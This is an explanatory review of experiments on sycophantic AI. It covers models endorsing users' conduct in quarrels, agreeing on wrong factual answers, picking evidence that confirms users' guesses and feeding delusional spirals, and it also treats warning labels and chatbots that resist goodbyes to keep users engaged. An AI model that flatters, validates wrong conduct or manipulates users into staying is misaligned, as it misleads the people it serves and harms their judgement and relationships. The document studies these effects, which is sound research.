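The most detailed evidence on personal advice appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher.
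- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those authors 51 per cent of the time.
- 6,560 statements about actions that could cause harm, including deceptive and illegal ones such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 per cent.

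Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the figure is close to the average of the three results above, and a relative increase over the forum's rate of zero is undefined. If so, the models affirmed users' actions in about 87 per cent of the general requests.

These rates, including the "87 per cent", cover only replies that took an explicit stand. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests did so. The models still endorsed users more than people did when the researchers counted the other replies in various ways. The models are also fairly old. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

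### Agreement in a personal quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum and read a single reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

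The table shows how much the agreeable version changed people's answers compared with the critical one. Most ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, but the two trust ratings used a scale from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (style of reply also varied) | Imagined conflict (stated source also varied) | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
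| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Return intention | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. In the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They rated its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

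Flattery's effects on trust are real but modest. Judging by the confidence intervals, Cohen's d in the live chat was about 0.3 for both kinds of trust and for intention to return, and about 0.6 for participants' belief that they were in the right. One conversation therefore changed people's view of themselves more than their view of the assistant.

Participants in these experiments wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, which was the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after an agreeable one. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference, though Cheng and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance.

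### Friendly wording and the AI label

In the first experiment, 804 people read replies in one of two styles. GPT-4o had rewritten half of the replies to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there", without changing the content. The friendly style did not significantly change whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. So changing an assistant's tone probably won't undo the influence of its verdict.

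Style did matter for trust in the adviser's integrity. The interaction between style and taking the person's side was −0.57, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. If Cheng and colleagues coded the styles as 0 and 1, as is usual, taking the person's side raised this kind of trust by 0.61 points in a neutral style and by only 0.04 in a friendly one. This is weak evidence, but Sun and Wang found a similar pattern, in which agreement made an assistant seem less authentic when it came with compliments.

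In the second experiment, 801 people read the neutral replies, and the researchers told half of them that a person had written the text. People who believed this rated the reply 0.64 points higher for quality than those who thought an AI had written it. They also trusted the adviser's competence 0.56 points more and its integrity 1.09 points more, and were more inclined to come back. But the label did not significantly change how much the reply influenced people's view of the conflict.

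The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more an agreeable reply convinced them that they were right, and the less willing it left them to make amends. Some participants in the live chat called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair", about as often as others used such words for the critical model.

### Does flattery earn trust, or does criticism lose it?

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results can't show whether approval raised people's trust or disapproval lowered it. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may trust an assistant that says she behaved well more than one that says she behaved unacceptably, either because the first flattered her or because the second condemned her. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

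Nobody had judged the real conflicts that participants discussed in the live chat, whereas the imagined ones came with a public verdict that the person was in the wrong. The researchers had also deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been in the right. For them, the critical model was inaccurate, and trusting it less was reasonable.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 US participants talk to GPT-5.4-mini about social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions, which were objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or the model with no added prompt, and then rated it on five-point scales.

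People liked the objective version least. It averaged 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the model with no added prompt, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41. It also scored lower for respect than the other three versions, even though its prompt included an instruction to be respectful. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the unprompted model on any of these ratings.

So people may penalise an assistant for being less agreeable than they are used to, but not reward it for being more agreeable. The unprompted model already agreed with users often, which left little room for extra flattery to help. With about 50 people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The prompts also changed the assistant's tone, so it isn't clear whether people disliked the objective version's judgements or how it expressed them.

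The objective version received lower ratings, but people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, in roughly 37 per cent of discussions. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent of those with the unprompted one, although this difference became uncertain once Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

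In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and their final quality didn't differ detectably between versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. They revised more, but AI grading showed no clear benefit. Emails like these may be too easy for honest criticism to make much difference.

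### Political opinions

People also seem to mistake agreement for fairness when they talk about politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025) found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants also consistently preferred the sycophantic ones when given a choice.

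In the first experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot that validated their view, one with a chatbot that questioned it, and one with a chatbot that had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

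*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o with no special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had expected one. These are small shifts from brief conversations, and they don't support the idea that an ordinary chatbot makes everyone more extreme.

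Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to think they were above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Like Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests that a chatbot's agreement about one subject can affect how people see themselves more generally.

The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts that supported the user's view, while others validated it without giving any. The disagreeable chatbots also came in versions with and without facts. People ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation, however, was what made the conversations enjoyable.

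If this applies to business plans, "What a brilliant plan!" would make the groomer enjoy the conversation, but a list of mobile groomers that included the successes and left out the bankruptcies would do more to convince her. A setting that removed compliments could make the assistant less pleasant without making its advice more balanced.

### Praise without agreement

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested praise and friendliness in an assistant that never learned what the user thought. They asked 407 people in the UK to decide on the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants first read a report in which experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to the assistant, which was based on GPT-5.4 and argued that the experts had exaggerated. After the conversation, they decided again.

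The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the assistant with warmth, personal context, both or neither. All versions used the same arguments. The warm versions opened with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The versions with personal context explained the arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might have received an analogy from a hospital ward.

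Neither warmth nor personal context significantly changed people's emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. The neutral assistant with no personal context had the highest average for trust in competence, 5.09 out of 7. The others averaged 4.79 to 4.87, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reliance didn't change detectably either. Among people who had first approved the experts' budget, 54 to 60 per cent rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so even the plain assistant was influential.

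The cues did affect people's confidence in the experts. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth alone and personal context alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive than the plain version. With both, it was only 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring can look like attempts to persuade, and that references to someone's hobbies may seem out of place in a cool answer, but they didn't test either explanation.

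The study has some weaknesses as a test of warmth. People rated even the neutral assistants an average of 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so nobody talked to a truly cold one. The decision had no consequences for anyone. No group reconsidered the decision without an assistant, so some of the people who switched might have done so anyway. But the experiment is useful because it separates praise from agreement. The assistant praised people's questions, not their opinions, and trust stayed about the same.

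Trust and reliance also diverged among people who said they knew more about AI. They trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues think these people may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or may have used the assistant's arguments without thinking highly of it.

### When the question has a right answer

An early experiment seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a custom version that Carro had instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

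With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 participants (94 per cent) used the chatbot and followed its answers all the way through. With the sycophantic version, only 29 of 50 (58 per cent) did. The real difference in reliance may be even larger, because people could count as following the sycophantic version when it had only agreed with them. Someone who guesses June, hears the chatbot agree and then answers June counts as having followed it, although they would probably have said June anyway.

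Carro also measured stated trust with a questionnaire before and after the task, and showed half of each group the correct answer after every question.

| Chatbot | Correct answers shown? | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Yes | Fell significantly (p = 0.002) |
| Sycophantic | No | No significant change (p = 0.26) |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Yes | Rose significantly (p = 0.01) |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | No | Rose significantly (p = 0.03) |

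Carro concludes that sycophancy reduced trust whether or not people could check the answers. The questionnaire results support this only for those who saw the answers. They may have lost trust because the chatbot was wrong rather than because it was sycophantic.

However, people's comments suggest that many noticed the flattery without any help. Of the 25 who used the sycophantic version and never saw the answers, 16 followed it throughout. Fifteen of those 16 said its responses weren't reliable or accurate, and 12 explained that it just agreed with them. One of the few who were pleased wrote, "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

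The experiment was small, and Carro excluded 70 other people, some because they hadn't followed instructions and some because the custom chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. Carro describes the chatbot's agreement as highly exaggerated, and many participants recognised it as abnormal. Thirty-eight per cent said they would go on using language models under different conditions, for example with standard ChatGPT, so they had lost confidence only in this chatbot.

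### Flattering numbers and flattering words

A research team at MIT is studying flattery in decisions where facts matter, such as financial ones. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Numerical sycophancy moves an answer away from the facts and towards what the user believes. Verbal sycophancy uses flattery, reassurance and a tone that makes the answer feel good whether or not it is right. The team plans to vary the two separately and measure how much weight people give the AI's answer. LaMontagne reports no results because the experiment was still under way.

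An invented example shows why the distinction matters for reliance. The groomer expects 12 bookings a day, and an honest assistant estimates 5. Her final estimate depends on how much weight, from 0 to 1, she gives the advice:

final estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate)

With a weight of 0.4, she ends up at 12 + 0.4 × (5 − 12) = 9.2 bookings. A numerically sycophantic assistant might say 8 to avoid upsetting her. With the same weight, she ends up at 10.4, which is further from the truth. The softened figure helps only if it raises the weight above 0.7. If the assistant keeps the honest figure of 5 and adds kind words that raise the weight to 0.6, she ends up at 7.8, the closest of the three to the truth.

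Raux compares this to advice from a friend, which people sometimes take better when it is given kindly. It is unclear whether kind words make people give advice more weight, and Yazan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since praise and emojis didn't make people more likely to follow the assistant. But their participants had only just heard of the flood barrier, while the groomer is attached to her plan and might need more encouragement to hear that it is weak.

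### Why the results differ

The table shows how stated trust changed under different conditions, and what people did where the researchers measured it.

| Condition | Stated trust | What people did | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the user's conduct in a quarrel, compared with disapproval | Higher | Apologised less often in their messages | Cheng and colleagues |
| Ordinary, fairly agreeable model, compared with an objective one | Higher | Changed their opinions about equally often | Naveed and Fain |
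| Sycophantic model, compared with the ordinary one | No detectable difference | Changed their opinions about equally often | Naveed and Fain |
| Praise and emojis without agreement | No detectable difference | Switched decisions about equally often | Yazan and colleagues |
| Exaggerated agreement on facts, correct answers hidden | No significant change | 16 of 25 followed it throughout | Carro |
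| Exaggerated agreement on facts, correct answers shown | Lower | 13 of 25 followed it throughout | Carro |

The kind of question people ask probably explains part of the pattern. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants information they don't have, so a chatbot that politely repeats their guess is useless. But a person asking whether they treated a friend badly may take agreement as a considered verdict, and they have no correct answer to check it against later. This fits Eder and colleagues' finding that people trust an assistant more when it shares their opinions.

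How obvious the flattery is may also matter. Carro's chatbot agreed in an exaggerated way, while the agreeable replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts were GPT-4o's own and included reasons. Rehani and colleagues provide some evidence for this, having correlated trust and intention to return with each component of perceived sycophancy in two samples of nearly 300 people.

| Component | Correlation with trust | Correlation with return intention |
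|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Raters distrusted chatbots that seemed to grovel, liked ones that seemed enthusiastic, and didn't trust a chatbot any less for agreeing uncritically. Combining all three traits into a single score would hide most of this, since the effects partly cancel out. But the raters were onlookers, not the people being flattered, and someone who already distrusted a chatbot might have been quicker to call its praise excessive.

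The two explanations are hard to separate because Carro's flattery was obvious and about facts, while Cheng and colleagues' was subtler and about personal conduct. Naveed and Fain partly tested them with a strongly sycophantic version of a model that blatantly agreed with people on matters of opinion. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary model, which suggests that the kind of question matters more than how obvious the agreement is, but this was only one small study. A better test would use subtle and blatant versions of the same flattery on both factual questions and quarrels, with an ordinary assistant for comparison.

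The last difference is between what people say and what they do. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI but were equally influenced by it. Most of Carro's participants who kept following the sycophantic chatbot without seeing the answers called it unreliable. Conversely, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their behaviour when they had a real incentive to choose well.

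All of these experiments also measured people's reactions within a single session. Minutes after the conversation, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated their intention to return, and Carro's participants spent less than half an hour on the task. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, who has found that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer people talk to them. Longer conversations could therefore make an assistant more persuasive, or make its flattery easier to notice.

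## Does knowing that the praise is insincere protect people?

In experiments, people who read a warning about flattery trust the assistant slightly less, but the warning doesn't reliably change what they conclude from its advice. A user who knows that an assistant flatters everyone could give its praise less weight. But users rarely know this for certain, so even someone who reasons perfectly would find the praise hard to discount.

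### What a rational listener would do

Suppose the groomer is 60 per cent sure that her plan is sound. An honest adviser would agree with her 80 per cent of the time if she is right and 30 per cent of the time if she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, an honest adviser's agreement should raise her confidence to 80 per cent:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

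A flatterer would agree 95 per cent of the time either way, so a flatterer's agreement should not change what the person being advised believes. If she thinks the two kinds of adviser are equally likely, she should average their rates of agreement.

| Adviser | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Her confidence after agreement | Her confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
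| Honest | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Flatterer | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Could be either, at even odds | 87.5% | 62.5% | 68% | 33% |

The last row shows that she should give praise from a suspected flatterer less than half the weight of praise from an honest adviser. Criticism from either deserves nearly the same weight, because flatterers rarely criticise.

Agreement should also make her more suspicious. One agreeable answer raises the chance that her chatbot is a flatterer from 50 to 61 per cent. Five agreeable answers, to unrelated questions she was equally sure about, raise it to about 91 per cent.

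Too much suspicion also has a downside. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people more accurate on questions with a right answer and brought their choices closer together. Someone who dismissed its advice as flattery would have missed that benefit. The researchers caution that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

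### When the flatterer picks the evidence

An assistant can also please people by choosing which examples to show them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who mentions a hypothesis to a chatbot and gets back the sort of evidence she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. She doesn't know that the evidence was selected to fit her hypothesis, so she treats it as an independent sample of the world.

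In the groomer example, suppose many groomers are each 60 per cent sure of their plans, so that 60 per cent of them tell the chatbot the plan is good and 40 per cent tell it the plan is bad. Good plans produce encouraging evidence 80 per cent of the time and bad plans 30 per cent. The chatbot produces evidence as if whatever each groomer said were true, so 60 per cent of them (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) see encouraging evidence and become 80 per cent sure. The other 40 per cent see discouraging evidence and drop to 30 per cent. Their average confidence therefore stays at 60 per cent (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30), whether the plans are good or bad. With unbiased evidence, it would have risen to 70 per cent for good plans and fallen to 45 per cent for bad ones.

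As a group, the groomers learn nothing. But a groomer who keeps getting evidence that matches the same hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. Her reasoning is sound except for her assumption about where the evidence comes from.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and it gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule. If someone guessed "increases by two", 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 would refute it.

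| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to validate people enthusiastically but none about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of that group found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

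The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences was too small to rule out chance. People in the random group were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. Nobody warned the participants that the examples might be selective, so the experiment shows how people perform without that knowledge.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of this knowledge in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false belief and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In some versions she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, while in others she knows that it may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99 per cent sure of the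 false belief.

Knowing about sycophancy made the problem much rarer but didn't eliminate it. When 10 to 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, the informed user was still more likely to go wrong than with an impartial chatbot. When most replies were sycophantic, she noticed quickly and stopped listening. She also did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts to please her than with one that made facts up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

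But her remaining risk is small. By the rules of probability, a user who starts undecided and correctly understands the possible strategies will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. This figure is an average over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. Their result is also a best case, since real people don't calculate like this.

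### Compliments that people see through

People may dismiss a compliment and still be affected by it. Chan and Sengupta tested this in 2010 with an advertisement for a fictional department store. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the ad praised its readers' sense of style, and participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes.

HKUST, the researchers' university in Hong Kong, describes one of the studies, in which 55 students read such a leaflet. The researchers measured the students' instant reaction to the store (the implicit attitude) and their considered opinion (the explicit attitude), then asked about the store again three days later. The instant reactions were more favourable than the considered opinions, and they better predicted how likely the students said they were to shop there and to join the store's club.

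Chan and Sengupta suspected that flattery works because people want to feel good about themselves. They had some participants write about a trait they wanted to change and others about a trait they valued. Flattery had a stronger effect on the implicit attitudes of people who had just criticised themselves than on those who had affirmed themselves. A user who asks a chatbot for reassurance on a bad day may therefore be easier to flatter, even if she knows it is flattering her.

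The study could link attitudes only to what people said they would do, because the store was invented. With 55 people, it also can't easily show which of two attitudes is the better predictor. A correlation of 0.3 in a sample of that size could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.52. A chatbot can also argue with people and answer their questions, which a shop's leaflet can't do.

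### A warning above the chat

The most direct test with a chatbot is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers recruited people who had been in an ambiguous dispute, such as one about excluding someone, and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each person discussed the dispute with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, as Cheng and colleagues had done in their earlier live chat.

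Everyone talked to the same sycophantic model, but the banner above the chat differed between four groups:

- no banner
- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- a warning that the chatbot is AI and may agree with and validate you "even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a sentence about negative effects on people's relationships and well-being

The table shows the effect of each banner as Cohen's d, compared with no banner. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

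| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Return intention | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
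| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain AI label, the focus of recent legislative proposals, had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings made people a little more wary. A randomly chosen person who saw the sycophancy warning would have less moral trust in the chatbot than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55 per cent of the time. The longer warning also lowered people's ratings of reply quality (d = −0.14). But neither warning clearly changed how people judged their own conduct or whether they wanted to make amends.

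The title's "but not its influence" is stronger than these results support. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to count a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals include improvements of up to 0.19 with the shorter warning and 0.20 with the longer one. For willingness to repair, the shorter warning could have helped by up to 0.17. Only the longer warning's effect on repair, at most 0.09, meets the criterion. The difference between the drop in trust and the drop in people's belief that they were right could also be due to chance.

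Even the most favorable of these figures is small. In the earlier live chat, people felt more in the right by about 0.6 standard deviations after talking to an agreeable model than to a critical one. A warning that reduced this difference by 0.20 would remove a third of it. The label experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it can't show how much influence the label could have removed.

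### Why didn't the warnings change people's minds?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The labels didn't significantly reduce those feelings. This fits Chan and Sengupta's results, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the feelings made people think they were right. The chatbot also gave people reasons, and a good reason to think you behaved well stays persuasive even if you distrust its source. Rathje and colleagues' results on one-sided facts are consistent with this.

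People may also doubt that a general warning applies to them. Psychologists use the term "third-person effect" for the tendency to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects oneself. The word "may" in the banner makes this doubt easier, since a reader can accept the warning and still believe that this time the chatbot agrees because she is right.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could make people rely on the system more, by giving them a false sense that they understand it. This has some support, since Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow its advice. But if this effect had been strong, the labelled groups should have felt more in the right than the unlabelled one, and they felt slightly less so. At most, it could have cancelled out some of the labels' benefit.

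### Political conversations

Warnings seem to help just as little when the flattery is about politics. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

Yet a similar warning was effective in another study of political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes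 by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60).

The two kinds of experiment differ in whose side the chatbot took. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the person's opinion, unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale, in which case the researchers chose the chatbot's side at random. A warning about such a chatbot gives people an excuse to keep their existing opinion. If the chatbot flattered them, they would have to use the same warning to doubt a conclusion they like.

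*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the same readiness to dismiss an opponent. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their side made it less persuasive, so the suspicion did harm by helping people keep a mistaken belief.

The wording may matter too. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned manipulation and hidden motives, whereas the banner about sycophancy described a habit. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but the effect was almost the same as with the general warning alone (3.5 points out of 100 compared with 3.2). This is some evidence against the idea that warnings fail because they are too general, though it doesn't show what would happen with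 a chatbot that agrees with the user.

### Can people learn to notice flattery?

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching people about a chatbot's manipulative tactics in advance with alerting them to the tactics as they occurred. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used such tactics, including sycophancy and favouring certain brands. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand. Two others got an alert from an animated dog whenever a separate program detected a tactic. One group in each pair also had to write a response. A fifth group had no help.

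Eighty per cent of people never flagged a manipulative message. They flagged only 4 per cent of the sycophantic messages, and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77 per cent of those cases. Learning about the tactics beforehand didn't significantly reduce how often people complied. Simple alerts reduced compliance from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response, compliance was 63 per cent, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

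The alerts worked without making people better at flagging manipulation or more aware of it afterwards. They may have worked because they interrupted people just before a decision, while a banner that never changes is easy to stop noticing. But each group had only about 30 people, and the main result combines five tactics, so it's unclear how much the alerts helped against sycophancy in particular.

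General lessons about AI may not help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy didn't make people rely less on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### Is a user's own suspicion stronger than a label?

A banner gives a rational reader fairly little information. If it raises the groomer's estimate that her assistant is a flatterer from 50 to 70 per cent, the assistant's praise should raise her confidence in her plan from 60 to 64 per cent. Without the banner, it should rise to 68. The small effects of labels may be partly reasonable, because many people presumably already knew that chatbots can be too agreeable.

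She learns more by catching the assistant flattering her. If it praises two ideas that she knows are bad, the odds that it is a flatterer rise from even to about ten to one, and its praise for her plan should then raise her confidence only to 61 per cent. She would also find it harder to dismiss flattery in her own conversations as somebody else's problem.

But people don't always act on their own suspicions. Some of Carro's participants kept following a chatbot they called unreliable. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but their delusions continued to grow. These are extreme cases, and the news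 is much less likely to cover people who became suspicious and stopped chatting.

None of these experiments compared the effect of a label with that of a suspicion people had formed themselves. Researchers could do this by having some participants describe their quarrel to the chatbot from each person's side and see it tell both sides that they had done nothing wrong. If those participants still felt as much in the right as people who had only read a label, a lack of convincing evidence would not fully explain why knowing that the praise is insincere fails to protect people.

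## What does simulated affection do to continued use?

At first, people like an affectionate assistant more than a reserved one, and a chatbot that objects to a goodbye can keep them in the conversation for another minute. It is much less clear whether affection brings them back month after month. Most experiments paid people to return, and the researchers who observed voluntary use couldn't tell whether affection had caused it.

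### Affection concerns the relationship

An assistant that calls the groomer's plan brilliant is praising her work. If it writes "I'll always be here for you", it is describing a relationship with her, and it could write that even after telling her the plan is hopeless. She can, at least in principle, check the praise against the plan, but she can't use the plan to judge whether the assistant cares. Whether the promise is kept also depends on a company's decisions, as the #keep4o protesters found out. Some remarks, such as "I'm so damn proud of you", both approve of what someone has done and imply a bond with them.

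Both quotations come from chats in *Generative Confidants*, a study in which 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly kept diaries for two weeks. Twelve of them received reminders that the AI was always available. Eight received claims of presence or feeling, such as "I feel this in my bones". Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

Companion apps go further because they sell a relationship. Replika's subscribers can choose whether their companion is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Neediness is another common feature, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?"

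Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so every week.

### Who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT?

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations so that nobody had to read them. The classifiers flagged signs such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, or the assistant using a pet name. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random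 sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

Power users' conversations contained more of these signs, but most power users still showed hardly any. Among about 6,000 mostly English-speaking users, the signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth. For a few people, they appeared in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

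The researchers also followed power users over time. The share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. Some of the decline may be due to how users were selected, since people who join a study on one of their busiest days of use are likely to be less absorbed later.

Custom instructions made no clear difference to how often the signs appeared. Perhaps few people use them to request affection, or some ask for more and others for less.

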